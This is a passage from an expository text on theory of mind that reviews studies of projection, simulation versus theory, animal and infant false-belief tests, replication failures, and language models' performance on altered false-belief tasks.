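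In a third version of Birch and Bloom's story, the violin was in a purple container that was not where Vicki had left the violin. Knowing this did not bias people in the same way. Their knowledge mattered mainly when they could see some reason for Vicki to look in the right container. This doesn't fit a simple leak of knowledge, and it suggests that people were thinking about her reasons as well as failing to suppress what they knew.

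### Owners and buyers

The students with the mugs underestimated the endowment effect in themselves, but the effect can also mislead people about each other. *Egocentric Empathy Gaps Between Owners and Buyers* (Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein, 2000) reports five studies in which both owners and buyers overestimated how close the other side's valuation of the object was to their own.

For example, suppose owners ask $6 for a mug and buyers offer $3. If each side allows for only half the difference, owners will expect offers of $4.50 and buyers will expect an asking price of $4.50. We would expect these predictions from simulators who can't fully imagine losing a mug they own or owning one they don't.

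But people may have other reasons for misjudging prices. Frederick (2012), in *Overestimating others' willingness to pay*, found a widespread tendency to overestimate what other people will pay for goods, and argued that it contributes to the gap between owners and buyers. *Why do we overestimate others' willingness to pay?* notes that this tendency has no single cause, and investigates whether it comes partly from beliefs about how well off other people are. Someone who overestimates most people's incomes could expect high offers for that reason, without projecting anything.

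This could explain the owners' mistake but not the buyers', because the buyers underestimated how much the owners would ask for. The buyers' mistake is therefore better evidence of projection.

### A theory that others are like me

Even clear evidence of projection does not show which mechanism produced it. Researchers often measure projection by the correlation between what people would choose themselves and what they predict for others, and treat a high correlation as a sign of simulation. The psychologists Bazinger and Kühberger objected that a theory containing the principle that others are like me could produce the same correlation. Suppose Anna is asked whether a new colleague will want tea or coffee. She might imagine being offered both, find that she would choose coffee, and attribute this choice to the colleague. Or, without running her decision-making system, she might remember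 that she prefers coffee and infer that the colleague, being like her, does too.

Statistics could also produce the correlation. If Anna has no idea how many people prefer coffee, her own preference is a sample of one. Starting from the assumption that every proportion is equally likely, the standard formula for updating after k successes in n cases is

(k + 1) / (n + 2).

If Anna prefers coffee, k and n are both 1, and she should estimate that two-thirds of people prefer it. If she prefers tea, k is 0 and she should estimate one-third. Coffee drinkers would predict more coffee drinking than tea drinkers would, and neither group would be making a mistake. If Anna had good information about 100 other people's preferences, her own would hardly change her estimate.

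Woo and Mitchell (2020), in *Simulation*, measured projection in three experiments with 193 people in total. Participants rated how well 100 statements, such as "enjoy exercising", applied to themselves and to two strangers. In one experiment, the strangers belonged to groups called Eagles and Rattlers, based only on whether their birthdays fell on even or odd dates. The two groups of participants differed significantly on only four of the 100 statements, about as many as expected by chance. Across the experiments, participants still gave a stranger ratings closer to their own when they felt more similar to that stranger.

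Woo and Mitchell describe this as selective simulation. It is poor statistics, since someone's birthday doesn't predict whether they enjoy exercising, but it could easily come from a theory that people in my group are like me. Their exploratory finding that people with unusual attitudes do not project less doesn't settle which explanation is right, because a simulator would have no warning that their own mind was unusual, and a theorist might not know it either.

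People sometimes seem to assume that others are like them even when this makes their choices look unwise. *Isn't everyone like me?* describes a game in which a player who wants the highest payoff should be less likely to choose an action if they expect their opponent to choose it too, much as a driver should avoid the road that everyone else will take. But players who cared mainly about their own payoff were more likely to choose an action the more they expected their opponent to choose it. They may have believed that others think as they do, or they may have chosen first and then used the same reasoning to predict their opponent.

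Schurz, Kogler and colleagues (2015), in *Differentiating Self-Projection from Simulation during Mentalizing*, used colours to try to separate projection from simulation. They asked 24 students which of two colours they preferred, and which a typical student and a typical retired person would prefer. Some pairs were clearly different colours, such as green and blue, and others were two shades of green. The researchers expected more simulation with the shades, because using a theory requires concepts and people have few concepts for the difference between two greens.

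The students' predictions matched their own choices more often for another student than for a retired person, and this difference was somewhat larger for the shades, as the simulation account would suggest. But brain areas associated with thinking about oneself were more active when the students made predictions about the other student, whichever kind of colours they saw. Schurz and colleagues concluded that projection includes processes like simulation but is not limited to them. If so, finding that someone projects does not show that they simulate.

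### Seeing one condition or both

In 1999, Perner, Kühberger and two colleagues published a method for deciding between theory and simulation that does not depend on this correlation. It uses questions like "What is the area of Brazil?", which most people can answer only by guessing. Their guesses depend on how the experimenter asks, and may change, for instance, with the length of the scale on which they mark their answers. The researchers asked observers to predict these differences, and varied whether each observer saw both ways of asking or only one.

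Seeing both scales should help an observer who uses a theory. If two questions differ only in the length of the scale, the observer will notice that the scale might matter and can look for a rule about it. A simulator gains nothing, because they imagine answering with each scale in turn and compare the results. Seeing both at once may even hinder them, since the people whose answers they are predicting saw only one. Harris raised the same objection to asking students about both kinds of lottery ticket together.

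Under this method, observers are therefore judged to be using theory if they predict more of the real difference when they see both conditions than when they see only one, and simulation if the reverse is true.

| Experiment | Difference to be predicted | Observers predicted it more strongly with | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Between answers on scales of different lengths | Both conditions | Theory |
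| 3 | Between free guesses, which were often far from the truth, and answers on a suitable scale, which were much more realistic | One condition | Simulation |

The method's great advantage is that its results can support either side. Earlier arguments from error relied only on whether predictions were wrong, and each side could explain the mistakes afterwards.

The researchers considered several proposals about which kinds of thinking people simulate. Stich and Nichols suggested that people simulate how others form beliefs but not how they decide what to do. This cannot explain the split, because all three experiments were about beliefs. Heal's proposal that people simulate only rational steps in thinking fits better, because realistic numbers on a scale give you a good reason to change your guess about Brazil, while the scale's length arguably does not.

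However, the conclusion that observers were simulating is less secure than it looks. An observer who sees both conditions in the third experiment also sees the realistic scale, and so learns roughly how big Brazil is, which the people who guessed freely did not know. An observer who can't set that knowledge aside will expect the free guesses to be more realistic than they were, and will underestimate the difference between the conditions. This is the curse of knowledge again, and it could affect a theorist as much as a simulator.

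Perner and Kühberger later applied the method to a choice between a certain sum of money and an even chance of double or nothing. Observers predicted the effect of raising the stake from €0.75 to €18 better when they saw both amounts, which suggests they used a theory. They accurately predicted the effect of describing the same choice in positive or negative terms only when they saw just one description, which suggests simulation. But anyone who sees both descriptions may notice that the options are identical. An observer whose theory is that people choose consistently would then wrongly predict no difference, so theory could also produce this error.

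The conclusion that people used a theory is safer, though still open to doubt. When an experimenter shows you two questions that differ in one respect, you may guess that the difference is supposed to matter. That guess relies on general knowledge, but it may be knowledge about experiments, which people might not use to predict each other in daily life.

### Changing the predictor's own decisions

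A more direct test is to change, without people knowing, how they make their own decisions and see whether their predictions of others change too. Stuchlý, Bavard and Gluth (2026), in *Deciding to simulate*, did this with 731 people who repeatedly chose between a small certain payoff and a gamble for a larger one.

In the first stage, one group saw mostly gambles with a high chance of winning and the other saw mostly gambles with a low chance. People judge an option partly against what they have seen recently, so a middling gamble should look worse to someone used to good ones. Both groups then saw the same balanced set of gambles. Some people chose for themselves, while others predicted the choices of an imaginary average person, or of one cautious person and one who liked risk.

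The table shows how much more often the group used to poor gambles accepted the risky option in the second stage, or predicted that someone else would. The gaps are in standard deviations, calculated from the published test results. The last column gives the correlation with people's own choices in the first stage, for the groups used to good and poor gambles respectively.

| Whose choices | Gap between the groups | p | Correlation with own earlier choices |
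|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | 0.22 | 0.076 | 0.78 and 0.70 |
| An average person's | 0.45 | < 0.001 | 0.24 and 0.29 |
| A cautious person's | 0.59 | < 0.001 | 0.42 and 0.29 |
| A risk-seeking person's | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.09 and 0.01 |

The correlations in the second and third rows are open to Bazinger and Kühberger's objection, since someone who knows that they avoid gambles could infer that others avoid them too. The gaps are much harder to explain that way. In the first stage, people used to good gambles had accepted the risky option far more often than the other group. If they had inferred others' choices from their own, they should have predicted more risk-taking than the other group did, but they predicted less, as we would expect if they were using a decision-making system that now undervalued middling gambles.

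A theorist could reply that the first stage changed how people read the gambles, so even a good theory would have had distorted information to work with. Stuchlý and colleagues suggest that the bias may arise when people take in the numbers. But then it should also have affected predictions about the risk-seeking person, and those showed almost no gap. Ignoring the gambles doesn't seem to explain this, since a model in which people ignored them when predicting that person's choices was not the best fit in any condition. This is a good argument against the theorist's reply, although the estimate of the bias for the risk-seeking person was too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

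If the difference between the two imaginary people is real, participants probably used their own decision-making to predict the cautious person's choices and something else to predict the risk-seeking person's, perhaps a rule that people who like risk accept most gambles. Stuchlý and colleagues had not expected this difference, and similarity does not fully explain it. They suggest that participants may have found the risk-seeking person hard to imagine.

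Oddly, the bias was also larger in predictions about others than in people's own choices. In the researchers' model, repeatedly choosing the risky option in the first stage made people value middling gambles less, but also gave them a habit of choosing the risky option. These two effects partly cancelled out in their own choices. The habit carried over less into predictions, so the change in value showed more there. Predicting a cautious person's choices therefore seems to share the step of valuing the options with choosing for oneself, but not every other step.

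Stuchlý and Gluth (2025), in *Neural dynamics of predicting others’ decisions*, found something similar when they recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 54 people. About a second after the two options appeared, there was a signal that depended on how far apart they were in value. The researchers could not detect any difference in this signal between people's own choices and their predictions of others' choices.

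These experiments used artificial choices between sums of money, and the 2026 study described the imaginary people only in words. Participants also had to "choose the way they would expect the other person to choose", which some may have taken to mean that they should choose for themselves. That could explain the result for the average person, but it is a less likely explanation for the cautious person, because participants were told that person's preferences.

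### Losing an emotion and failing to recognise it

Brain damage can change the predictor more drastically. In 2005, Goldman and the philosopher Chandra Sripada argued that people recognise an emotion in someone's face partly by using the system that produces the emotion in themselves. If so, people who lose that system should lose the ability both to feel the emotion and to recognise it, but keep both abilities for other emotions. Evans's account of tacit knowledge led us to look for this kind of paired deficit. One example is the difficulty people with Huntington's disease have in recognising disgust.

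Goldman and Sripada's argument also relied on fear. Some patients with damage to the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain, seem unable to feel fear or to recognise it in others, while their other emotions are intact. However, *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* describes evidence against both impairments. Two-week-old monkeys with amygdala damage showed more fear than healthy ones when they met other monkeys. SM, the most studied patient, shows a normal range of emotion in company. About half of the reported patients with this damage recognise fear normally.

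SM's difficulty with faces turned out to have a simpler cause. She did not look at people's eyes, which show fear more clearly than the rest of the face. When researchers told her to look at the eyes, she recognised fear as well as other people did. Anyone who missed this information would have made the same error, whether they used a theory or a simulation.

Research on psychopathy supports the pairing better. People with psychopathic traits report less fear, react less strongly when they expect something unpleasant, and are worse at recognising fear in others. According to *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?*, three meta-analyses confirmed the recognition problem, and one found that it was significantly greater for fear than for any other emotion. The problem affects recognition of voices as well as faces, so failing to look at people's eyes cannot fully explain it.

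But someone who has felt little fear all their life has also had little chance to learn about it. They may never have connected a certain tone of voice with the feeling, and so have a poorer theory of fear. *Associations between Feeling and Judging the Emotions of Happiness and Fear* found that people in the general population who felt fear or happiness only very weakly were less accurate at recognising that emotion. The researchers leave both explanations open, suggesting that people may use their own feelings at the moment of recognition, or that these feelings affect what they learn as they grow up. Feeling more fear also went with recognising happiness and surprise better, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each emotion has its own system for both feeling and recognising it.

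Someone who loses an emotion as an adult is therefore more informative, because they had decades to learn about it first. The patients with Huntington's disease still know what disgust is, so they have probably lost something other than a theory. *Expanding Simulation Models of Emotional Understanding* discusses a larger study, in which 108 people with damage to particular parts of the brain rated the emotions in faces. Among those who did badly, the damage overlapped most in an area on the right side that registers sensations from the body. This suggests that people partly reproduce the bodily side of an emotion to recognise it, though showing a paired deficit would also require testing what the patients themselves felt.

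Even a convincing paired deficit would be little evidence of how people predict where Maxi will look for his chocolate. Recognising disgust in a face is a different task, and people could easily do it by simulation while using a theory to predict Maxi's search.

### How often two predictors make the same mistakes

Besides examining the kind of mistake people make, researchers can give two predictors the same long list of questions and count how often both get the same ones wrong. Their overall rate of agreement is a poor measure of shared error, because two accurate predictors will agree on most questions whatever their mechanisms.

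Suppose two predictors each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the questions and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they should agree on 82% by chance. A statistic called kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, measures how far they exceed this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

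If the two predictors agree on 96% of the questions, κ is (0.96 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.78. It would be 0 if they agreed only as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they always agreed. Each predictor gets 10 questions out of 100 wrong, and eight of these are the same questions for both. We would expect only one shared mistake by chance.

It is tempting to conclude that such predictors must work in the same way. But the expected agreement assumes that all the questions are equally hard. Suppose instead that 88 of the 100 are so easy that any competent predictor gets them right, and the other 12 are misleading, so that each predictor gets them wrong five times out of six. Each still scores 90% on average. On a misleading question, they will agree with a probability of

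(5/6)² + (1/6)² = 26/36,

or about 72%. They will therefore agree on about 97 questions in all, and κ will be about 0.81. This is higher than in the first example, although neither predictor's answer to a misleading question depends in any way on the other's. All they share is a tendency to be misled by the same questions. A question about Milgram's volunteers could mislead a theorist who overestimates how rational people are, and also a simulator who is too calm to imagine the volunteers' stress.

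Shared training has the same effect. Suppose a simple table and a large neural network both learn from the 100 recorded days of Anna's umbrella use, and both come to rely on the clouds. Once a coin flip decides the forecast, they will be wrong on exactly the same days, and κ will be 1. Their mistakes would show that they had learned the same regularity, but not that they calculated the answer by the same steps. Centaur's human-like mistakes could have the same explanation.

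A low κ can also mislead. Two people who both simulate Vicki may make different mistakes because they have different quirks or imagine different things about her. A difference in accuracy also limits how high κ can go. If one predictor is right 90% of the time and the other 70%, they can agree on at most 80% of the questions, and κ cannot be higher than about 0.41, even if the weaker predictor gets every question wrong that the better one does.

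Researchers can deal with part of the problem by comparing predictors on questions of similar difficulty, or by checking whether κ is higher between two predictors than between either of them and a third known to work differently. Questions with more than two answers also help, since predictors can then be wrong in different ways. For example, Ruffman could not have found that children choose red over yellow by asking a yes-or-no question.

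## Apes and infants: reading minds or reading behaviour

Infants and apes can't say what they think someone believes, so psychologists infer their expectations from where they look and what they try to take. In experiments published in 2001, Michael Tomasello and colleagues put a low-ranking chimpanzee and a dominant one on opposite sides of an enclosure with two barriers. A person hid food on the low-ranking animal's side of one barrier while the dominant chimpanzee's door was either open or shut. The researchers then released both chimpanzees, giving the low-ranking one a head start.

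Heyes (2014) reports in *Animal mindreading* that the low-ranking chimpanzees seemed more likely to get the food if the dominant's door had been shut. They also did better if the dominant had seen where the person first put the food but not where it was moved afterwards. Tomasello's group concluded that chimpanzees have some understanding of what others see and know. Heyes mentions the simpler possibility that a dominant who knows where the food is will head straight for it and scare the low-ranking one off.

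### The behaviour-rule argument

Better controls might exclude that possibility, but Daniel Povinelli and colleagues have an objection that applies however good the controls are. Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, sets it out roughly as follows:

1. A chimpanzee that reads minds has to infer what the dominant saw from something observable, such as an open door.
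2. It then has to infer what the dominant will do from what the dominant saw.
3. If it knows both of these things, it also knows that a dominant with an open door will go for the food.
4. A chimpanzee that knew only this last fact would act in exactly the same way.

In *Chimpanzee minds*, Povinelli and Vonk (2003) accept that chimpanzees form concepts of regularities in behaviour, but argue that "no explanatory power or economy of expression is gained" by supposing that the animals also think about mental states. Povinelli's group agrees that chimpanzees act as if they understood that others can see. The two sides therefore disagree only about the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

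The same argument applies to Maxi. Perner pointed out that an infant could predict where Maxi will search from the rule that people look for a thing where they last saw it. Unlike a table of past behaviour, this rule covers new objects and hiding places, but it does not refer to beliefs. Even "saw" could just mean that Maxi's eyes were open and pointing at the chocolate. The rule passes the standard test but fails in other stories, though it can then be revised to fit them.

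| What happens after Maxi's mother moves the chocolate | Where Maxi looks | What the rule predicts | Possible patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | First cupboard | First cupboard | None needed |
| His sister tells him about the move | Second cupboard | First cupboard | "... or where someone has since told them it is" |
| His sister tells him, but he thinks she is joking | First cupboard | Second cupboard, after the first patch | "... unless the speaker was laughing" |
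| He finds a trail of crumbs leading to the second cupboard | Second cupboard | First cupboard | "... or where a trail leads" |

A child who passes all four tests is not using the original rule but might be using the patched one, and a defender of the rule can always add more patches. The patch about laughing is also imprecise, since Maxi's sister could joke with a straight face. The obvious improvement, "unless they don't believe the speaker", refers to belief, the mental state that the rule was supposed to replace.

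### One inner variable or many rules

The psychologist Andrew Whiten bases his reply on how scientists explain behaviour. A rat that has gone without water, eaten dry food or been injected with salt solution may press a lever for water more often, drink more or put up with a bitter taste. A scientist could link each of the three causes to each of the three effects, which takes nine rules, or link them all to a single inner variable, thirst, which takes six. Whiten suggests that an animal reads minds if it uses an inner variable in this way for other animals, treating many different situations alike because in all of them the other animal knows where the food is.

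This is the saving that the belief predictor made when it replaced 100 entries about Anna with 20 links. In general, m cues and n actions need m × n separate rules, but only m + n links through an inner variable. The inner variable needs fewer links when

(m − 1)(n − 1) > 1.

With two cues and two actions, both methods need four links. With one cue and one action, which is all that many experiments test, the direct rule is simpler. *Snipping or Editing?* examines an argument by the philosopher Elliott Sober, who counts steps instead of links. By that measure, the behaviour reader always looks simpler, because it goes from beliefs about the dominant's behaviour to its own action without forming beliefs about the dominant's mind. Which hypothesis is simpler therefore depends on what we count, and evolution need not have produced the simplest mechanism anyway.

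Whiten's proposal suggests an experiment. If an animal uses an inner variable, a new cue should immediately affect all the actions that depend on that variable. Heyes imagines a chimpanzee called Arthur, who is slow to approach food after seeing a dominant chimpanzee hide it. He now sees the dominant watching another animal that keeps glancing at the hiding place, and he is slow again, although he has never lost food in that situation. Arthur may have inferred that the dominant knows where the food is. He may also be slow because glancing at a hiding place looks like hiding something there, or because he has often seen glancing and hiding together. Experiments on rats show that animals can transfer what they have learned through associations like these, so Arthur's slowness would be weaker evidence of an inner variable than Whiten supposed.

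Halina accepts that no single experiment can exclude a behaviour rule, but denies that this is a special problem for research on animals. The philosopher Carl Hempel had noticed that if a theory successfully uses unobservable entities to connect observations, a law could always connect those observations directly. Few scientists see this as a reason to give up theories. Halina's solution is to look at many experiments together. Chimpanzees treat someone as unable to see an object when that person faces away from it, has closed eyes or is behind an opaque barrier. These situations have no obvious observable feature in common, but in all of them the person can't see the object.

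Halina also objects that behaviour rules "predict" results only after researchers have found them. This is a fair criticism of a hypothesis that can be revised without limit, but not of a rule stated in advance. For example, the rule that people look for things where they last saw them makes a definite and wrong prediction about what Maxi does when his sister tells him of the move. In *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology* (2015), Halina adds that data support a hypothesis only if the experiment could have shown it to be false, and that existing experiments test mind-reading in this way but not its rivals. That is a reason to state the rivals more exactly, but it is not evidence that they are false.

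Buckner argues in *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading* that the difficulty is about what any mental representation represents. We recognise cows by their looks, their mooing and the smell of manure. A horse in a good cow costume, with recorded moos and the right smell, would fool us. Yet we don't conclude that people have no concept of a cow and think only about looks, moos and smells. Anyone who argues that chimpanzees don't think about seeing, because they detect it through cues, has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to us and cows.

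Buckner uses an experiment designed by the philosopher Robert Lurz to show how hard it is to rule out explanations based on behaviour rules. A low-ranking chimpanzee learns that a dominant chimpanzee takes real yellow bananas and ignores fake orange ones. It also learns, from other objects, that a transparent red barrier makes yellow things look orange. If it then takes a yellow banana from behind a red barrier, Lurz argues, it must understand that the dominant sees the banana as orange. But the chimpanzee could have learned that yellow things behind red barriers should be treated the same way as orange things in the open. It could then predict what the dominant will do without considering how anything looks to the dominant.

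Buckner suggests testing whether animals can learn new signs of the same mental state and combine them with the old ones. If an animal keeps adjusting the cues it uses so that they indicate more accurately what others see, it is reasonable to say that it represents seeing. On this account, an animal can have the concept of seeing without learning every cue, so failing with one cue would not show that it lacks the concept.

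### The goggles test

In 1998 Heyes proposed a test that children cannot pass just by having observed other people. Suppose one child tries on a blindfold that looks opaque but is see-through, and another tries on an identical-looking one that really is opaque. Neither has seen anyone else wear such a blindfold. Both then watch Maxi put on a blindfold like theirs before his mother moves the chocolate. A rule learned only from how people behave would give both children the same prediction, because they are watching the same scene. If their predictions differ, they must be using what they learned from their own experience of seeing or not seeing.

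In 2011, Atsushi Senju and colleagues tried this with 36 infants aged 18 months. Half spent five minutes with opaque blindfolds and half with see-through ones. All then watched a video in which a puppet put a toy into the left-hand box of two. A woman put on a blindfold, the puppet took the toy away, and she took the blindfold off. If she had not seen the puppet take the toy, she should reach for the left-hand box. If she had seen it, she would have no reason to prefer either box.

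Testing apes took longer. Chimpanzees failed a version of the test in which they could beg from a person whose visor or mask was either see-through or opaque. In 2015 Katja Karg and colleagues had more success when they made chimpanzees compete for food. The chimpanzees tried to steal food from behind an opaque screen more often than from behind one that looked the same but that they had earlier seen through.

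In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016) tested 41 apes with videos like the ones used for infants. The apes looked towards the place where a person falsely believed an object to be. This was surprising because apes had shown no reliable sign of passing false-belief tests in the earlier experiments that *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* reviews. But the apes could have succeeded by using the rule that people look for things where they last saw them.

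Kano, Krupenye and colleagues therefore combined the videos with the goggles test in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019). They showed 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans a large barrier covered in white cloth. For 24 of them, the cloth was translucent from close up, and for the other 23 it was opaque. The next day, after a short reminder, all the apes watched the same video. In it, Kong, a person in an ape costume, hides an object in one of two boxes while a man watches. The man then hides behind the barrier, and Kong moves the object to the other box before taking it away. The man comes back and reaches between the boxes for six seconds.

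Both teams recorded which side their subjects looked at first. They also calculated a looking score,

(time on target − time on the other side) / (total time on both),

where the target is the place where the person last saw the object if the covering was opaque. A score of 0 means no preference.

| | Infants | Apes |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the target, opaque group | 14 of 18 | No clear difference between the groups |
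| First look at the target, see-through group | 6 of 18 | No clear difference between the groups |
| p for the difference in first looks | 0.018 | 0.46 |
| p for the difference in looking scores | 0.012 | 0.033 |
| p for the opaque group's score against 0 | 0.03 | 0.019 |
| p for the see-through group's score against 0 | 0.15 | 0.42 |

Both experiments compared the two groups directly, a comparison missing from the argument about lottery tickets. The infants' result is clearer because both measures agree. The apes' result depends on one measure, and on only 30 of the 47 apes, because the other 17 didn't look at either box during the reach. With two measures, the chance that at least one would reach p < 0.05 by luck is between 5% and 10%. Kano and colleagues had reason to prefer the looking score, since it had given more consistent results in earlier studies, but the experiment needs repeating.

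Heyes raised several doubts about the infant findings. Infants used to see-through blindfolds may have been less distracted by the woman's blindfold and so more likely to notice the toy disappearing. Infants may also have known similar cloth from home, or the experimenter may have acted differently with the two kinds of blindfold. Kano and colleagues checked that both groups of apes paid equal attention to the barrier and to the object's movements, used cloth the apes didn't know, and had the same experimenter do the same things in both conditions.

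A modified behaviour rule can still explain the results. Lurz and Perner both suggested that an animal might learn from its own experience that a covering is transparent, and then apply a rule about transparent things. In Kano and colleagues' version, the rule is that agents search in the last place they had an unblocked line of sight to, and the ape has learned whether this kind of barrier blocks it. Heyes answers that nobody has independent evidence that animals think of transparency in this way, so the proposal shows only that no experiment ever excludes every alternative. The modified rule also differs from the original because the ape has to apply what it learned by looking through a barrier to someone else, which is a large part of what people mean by understanding that others see.

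Success in the goggles test is much weaker evidence about whether apes use a theory or simulation, because both would give the same prediction. An ape might learn that the barrier is opaque and use this in a theory of what others can see, or it might imagine itself behind the barrier.

Failures in the goggles test are hard to interpret too. Dogs failed a similar test, as the title of *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* indicates. But *Evidence against implicit belief processing in a blindfold task* reports no sign that a blindfolded character's belief influences human adults without their intending it. The effects found in similar earlier studies may have come from where people directed their attention. Or the blindfold task may have had too many steps, because participants had to recognise the blindfold, remember what it was like to wear it, apply this to the character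 and then work out her belief. Adults can do all this when they try, so a dog or an infant that fails might also have the ability and not use it.

### Signature limits

As an alternative to behaviour rules and full understanding of belief, Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed that infants, some animals and hurried adults use a minimal theory of mind to keep track of something simpler than beliefs. In Heyes's explanation of the theory, someone encounters an object when it is in their field, which depends on things like distance, lighting and which way they are facing. They register the object at the place where they most recently encountered it, and when they act on it, they act as if it were still there.

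Registration is enough to predict where Maxi will look, because he registers the chocolate in the first cupboard and does not encounter it again. But a registration always links an agent to a real object and a place. A predictor that relies on registrations should therefore fail when someone is wrong about which object they are looking at, or believes in something that has never existed. Apperly and Butterfill call these failures signature limits.

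Suppose Maxi wants a blue toy car. There is only one car, blue on one side and red on the other, but he doesn't know that.

1. The car rolls from the left-hand box to the right-hand box with its blue side facing him.
2. It turns round inside the right-hand box, where he can't see it.
3. It rolls back to the left-hand box with its red side facing him.

Maxi now thinks that there are two cars and that the blue one is in the right-hand box, so he will look there. A minimal predictor has recorded only that he last encountered this car going into the left-hand box, so it predicts that he will look on the left.

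The car really is on the left, so a child who says "left" might just be ignoring what Maxi believes, or might have lost track of a complicated story. To support Apperly and Butterfill's account, researchers therefore need to find children who pass stories about an object's place but fail equally difficult ones about its identity. Kano and colleagues say that apes still need a test of this kind, since their experiments so far have been about place.

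Heyes considers minimal theory of mind very promising but notes that it looks like a kind of behaviour reading, because encountering and registering both depend on observable relations between people, objects and places. Minimal theory of mind's rule that people act as if a thing is where they last encountered it is hard to tell apart from Perner's rule. The main difference is that a registration can guide any action on the object, whether Maxi is fetching the chocolate, hiding it or offering it to a friend, so it serves some of the same functions as Whiten's inner variable.

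*Differing views* reports a different kind of error, from an experiment on how things look to others. Chimpanzees and six-year-old children chose between two food sticks of equal length, one of which looked longer from a competitor's side. Both groups avoided the longer-looking stick more often when the competitor had already chosen. The children knew that the sticks were the same length, but the chimpanzees preferred the one that looked longer, so they might have been projecting that preference onto the competitor. When the researchers changed the set-up to remove the preference, the chimpanzees' choices no longer depended on the competitor. Chimpanzees apparently succeed when a competitor wants what they want, but not when they have to allow for a mistake that they don't share.

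Heyes wants researchers to consider still simpler processes of attention and memory, which would work the same way with no other mind present. In one experiment, adults counted the dots on the walls of a pictured room with a human figure in the middle. They were slower and made more mistakes when the figure could see fewer dots than they could, which seemed to show that they automatically tracked what it saw. But when other researchers replaced the figure with an arrow, the effect was just as strong. An arrow can't see, so the figure may have simply directed people's attention to one side.

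### What happened when researchers repeated the infant studies

A more basic problem with the looking studies is that other laboratories have often failed to replicate them. The original false-belief video for infants had two versions. In one, the woman sees the toy go into the first box and then the second, and someone removes it while she isn't looking. In the other, she misses both the move to the second box and the removal.

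| Version | Where she believes the toy is | Where the toy last was |
|---|---|---|
| She sees the move to the second box | Second box | Second box |
| She misses the move to the second box | First box | Second box |

According to Kano and colleagues, attempts to repeat the study with infants and adults succeeded overall with the first version but not with the second. In some attempts, people looked at the wrong box in the second version more often than expected by chance. They would do this if they were simply looking at the last place the toy had been, without considering the woman. This habit can't explain the difference between Senju's two groups, who saw the same toy disappear from the same box. It can't explain the apes' looks either, because Kano and colleagues deliberately used the second version.

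Other kinds of test have given mixed results. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) repeated three types of infant experiment in *Replications of implicit theory of mind tasks with varying representational demands*. Two-year-olds who had a chance to help someone were again sensitive to what that person didn't know, and 18-month-olds behaved much as those in the original study of a similar ability had. But the looking-time tests produced no evidence that infants use others' false beliefs to predict behaviour. Powell and colleagues point out that infants could pass some of the published tests just by tracking whether someone knows a fact, without representing a false belief.

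The ManyBabies project, in which many laboratories run the same experiment, started with this simpler ability. The researchers wrote their plan, *Epistemic State-Based Action Anticipation*, before collecting the data, as an article with gaps for the results. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025) reports what they found. The 703 adults looked in clearly different ways depending on whether a character knew where something was. The 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not distinguish the two cases in the way the researchers had predicted, although toddlers in pilot studies had correctly anticipated simple actions towards a goal. The researchers don't know whether the toddlers lacked the ability or the test failed to bring it out.

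Toddlers may be better at judging people than at predicting what they will do. *Toddlers social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022) reports that toddlers evaluated characters by their intentions, even when a false belief about a toy's location stopped a character's attempt to help from succeeding. This is a different ability from anticipating where someone will look, so the results don't vindicate the earlier experiments. Until experiments reliably show that toddlers anticipate what an ignorant or mistaken person will do, there is little point in asking whether they do it by using behaviour rules or by tracking the person's registrations or beliefs.

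## Language models on altered theory-of-mind tests

A language model can answer a question about Maxi in words, so researchers don't have to infer its prediction from eye movements. But its training text probably includes the standard tests and many retellings of them. A model might therefore pick the right cupboard by repeating an answer from that text, much as Block's machine would repeat a stored one.

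### Early successes and altered stories

In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that language models could pass false-belief tests. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do (recounted in Hu, Sosa and Ullman, *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, 2025). In one kind of task, a container full of ice cream is labelled "jam". A woman who has never seen the container reads the label and is delighted. She must think it contains jam, so the story implies that she loves jam.

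Tomer Ullman soon showed that small changes to these tests could make a model fail them. In one version, the container is transparent, so the woman can see the ice cream inside. Ice cream must therefore be what she loves, but GPT-3.5 gave "jam" a probability of 95%. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) compares such failures to those of a machine that multiplies correctly until someone makes a simple change to the numbers. Such a machine has evidently not learned a general method of multiplying.

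Natalie Shapira and colleagues then tested the transparent container on more stories, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each answered correctly 18.8% of the time. Guessing between the two answers would have given 50%, so the models were usually choosing the answer that matched the label.

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to find the step at which the models went wrong. They added different pieces of information to 14 of these stories and gave the models each version 20 times. The table shows the results for the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

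| What the story adds | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing except that the container is transparent | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 20% |
| She looks at it after reading the label | 40% |
| She looks at it and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks at it and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks at it and recognises what is inside | 90% |

GPT-4's answers depended on exactly what the woman recognised, so it was evidently doing more than identifying a familiar type of story. Pi and colleagues conclude that it failed to make the common-sense inference that someone who looks at something recognises it. But that inference is close to the theory-theorists' law of sight, so the missing step was part of theory of mind itself. We would expect this kind of mistake from a predictor whose theory lacks a rule.

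### Matching behaviour and matching computation

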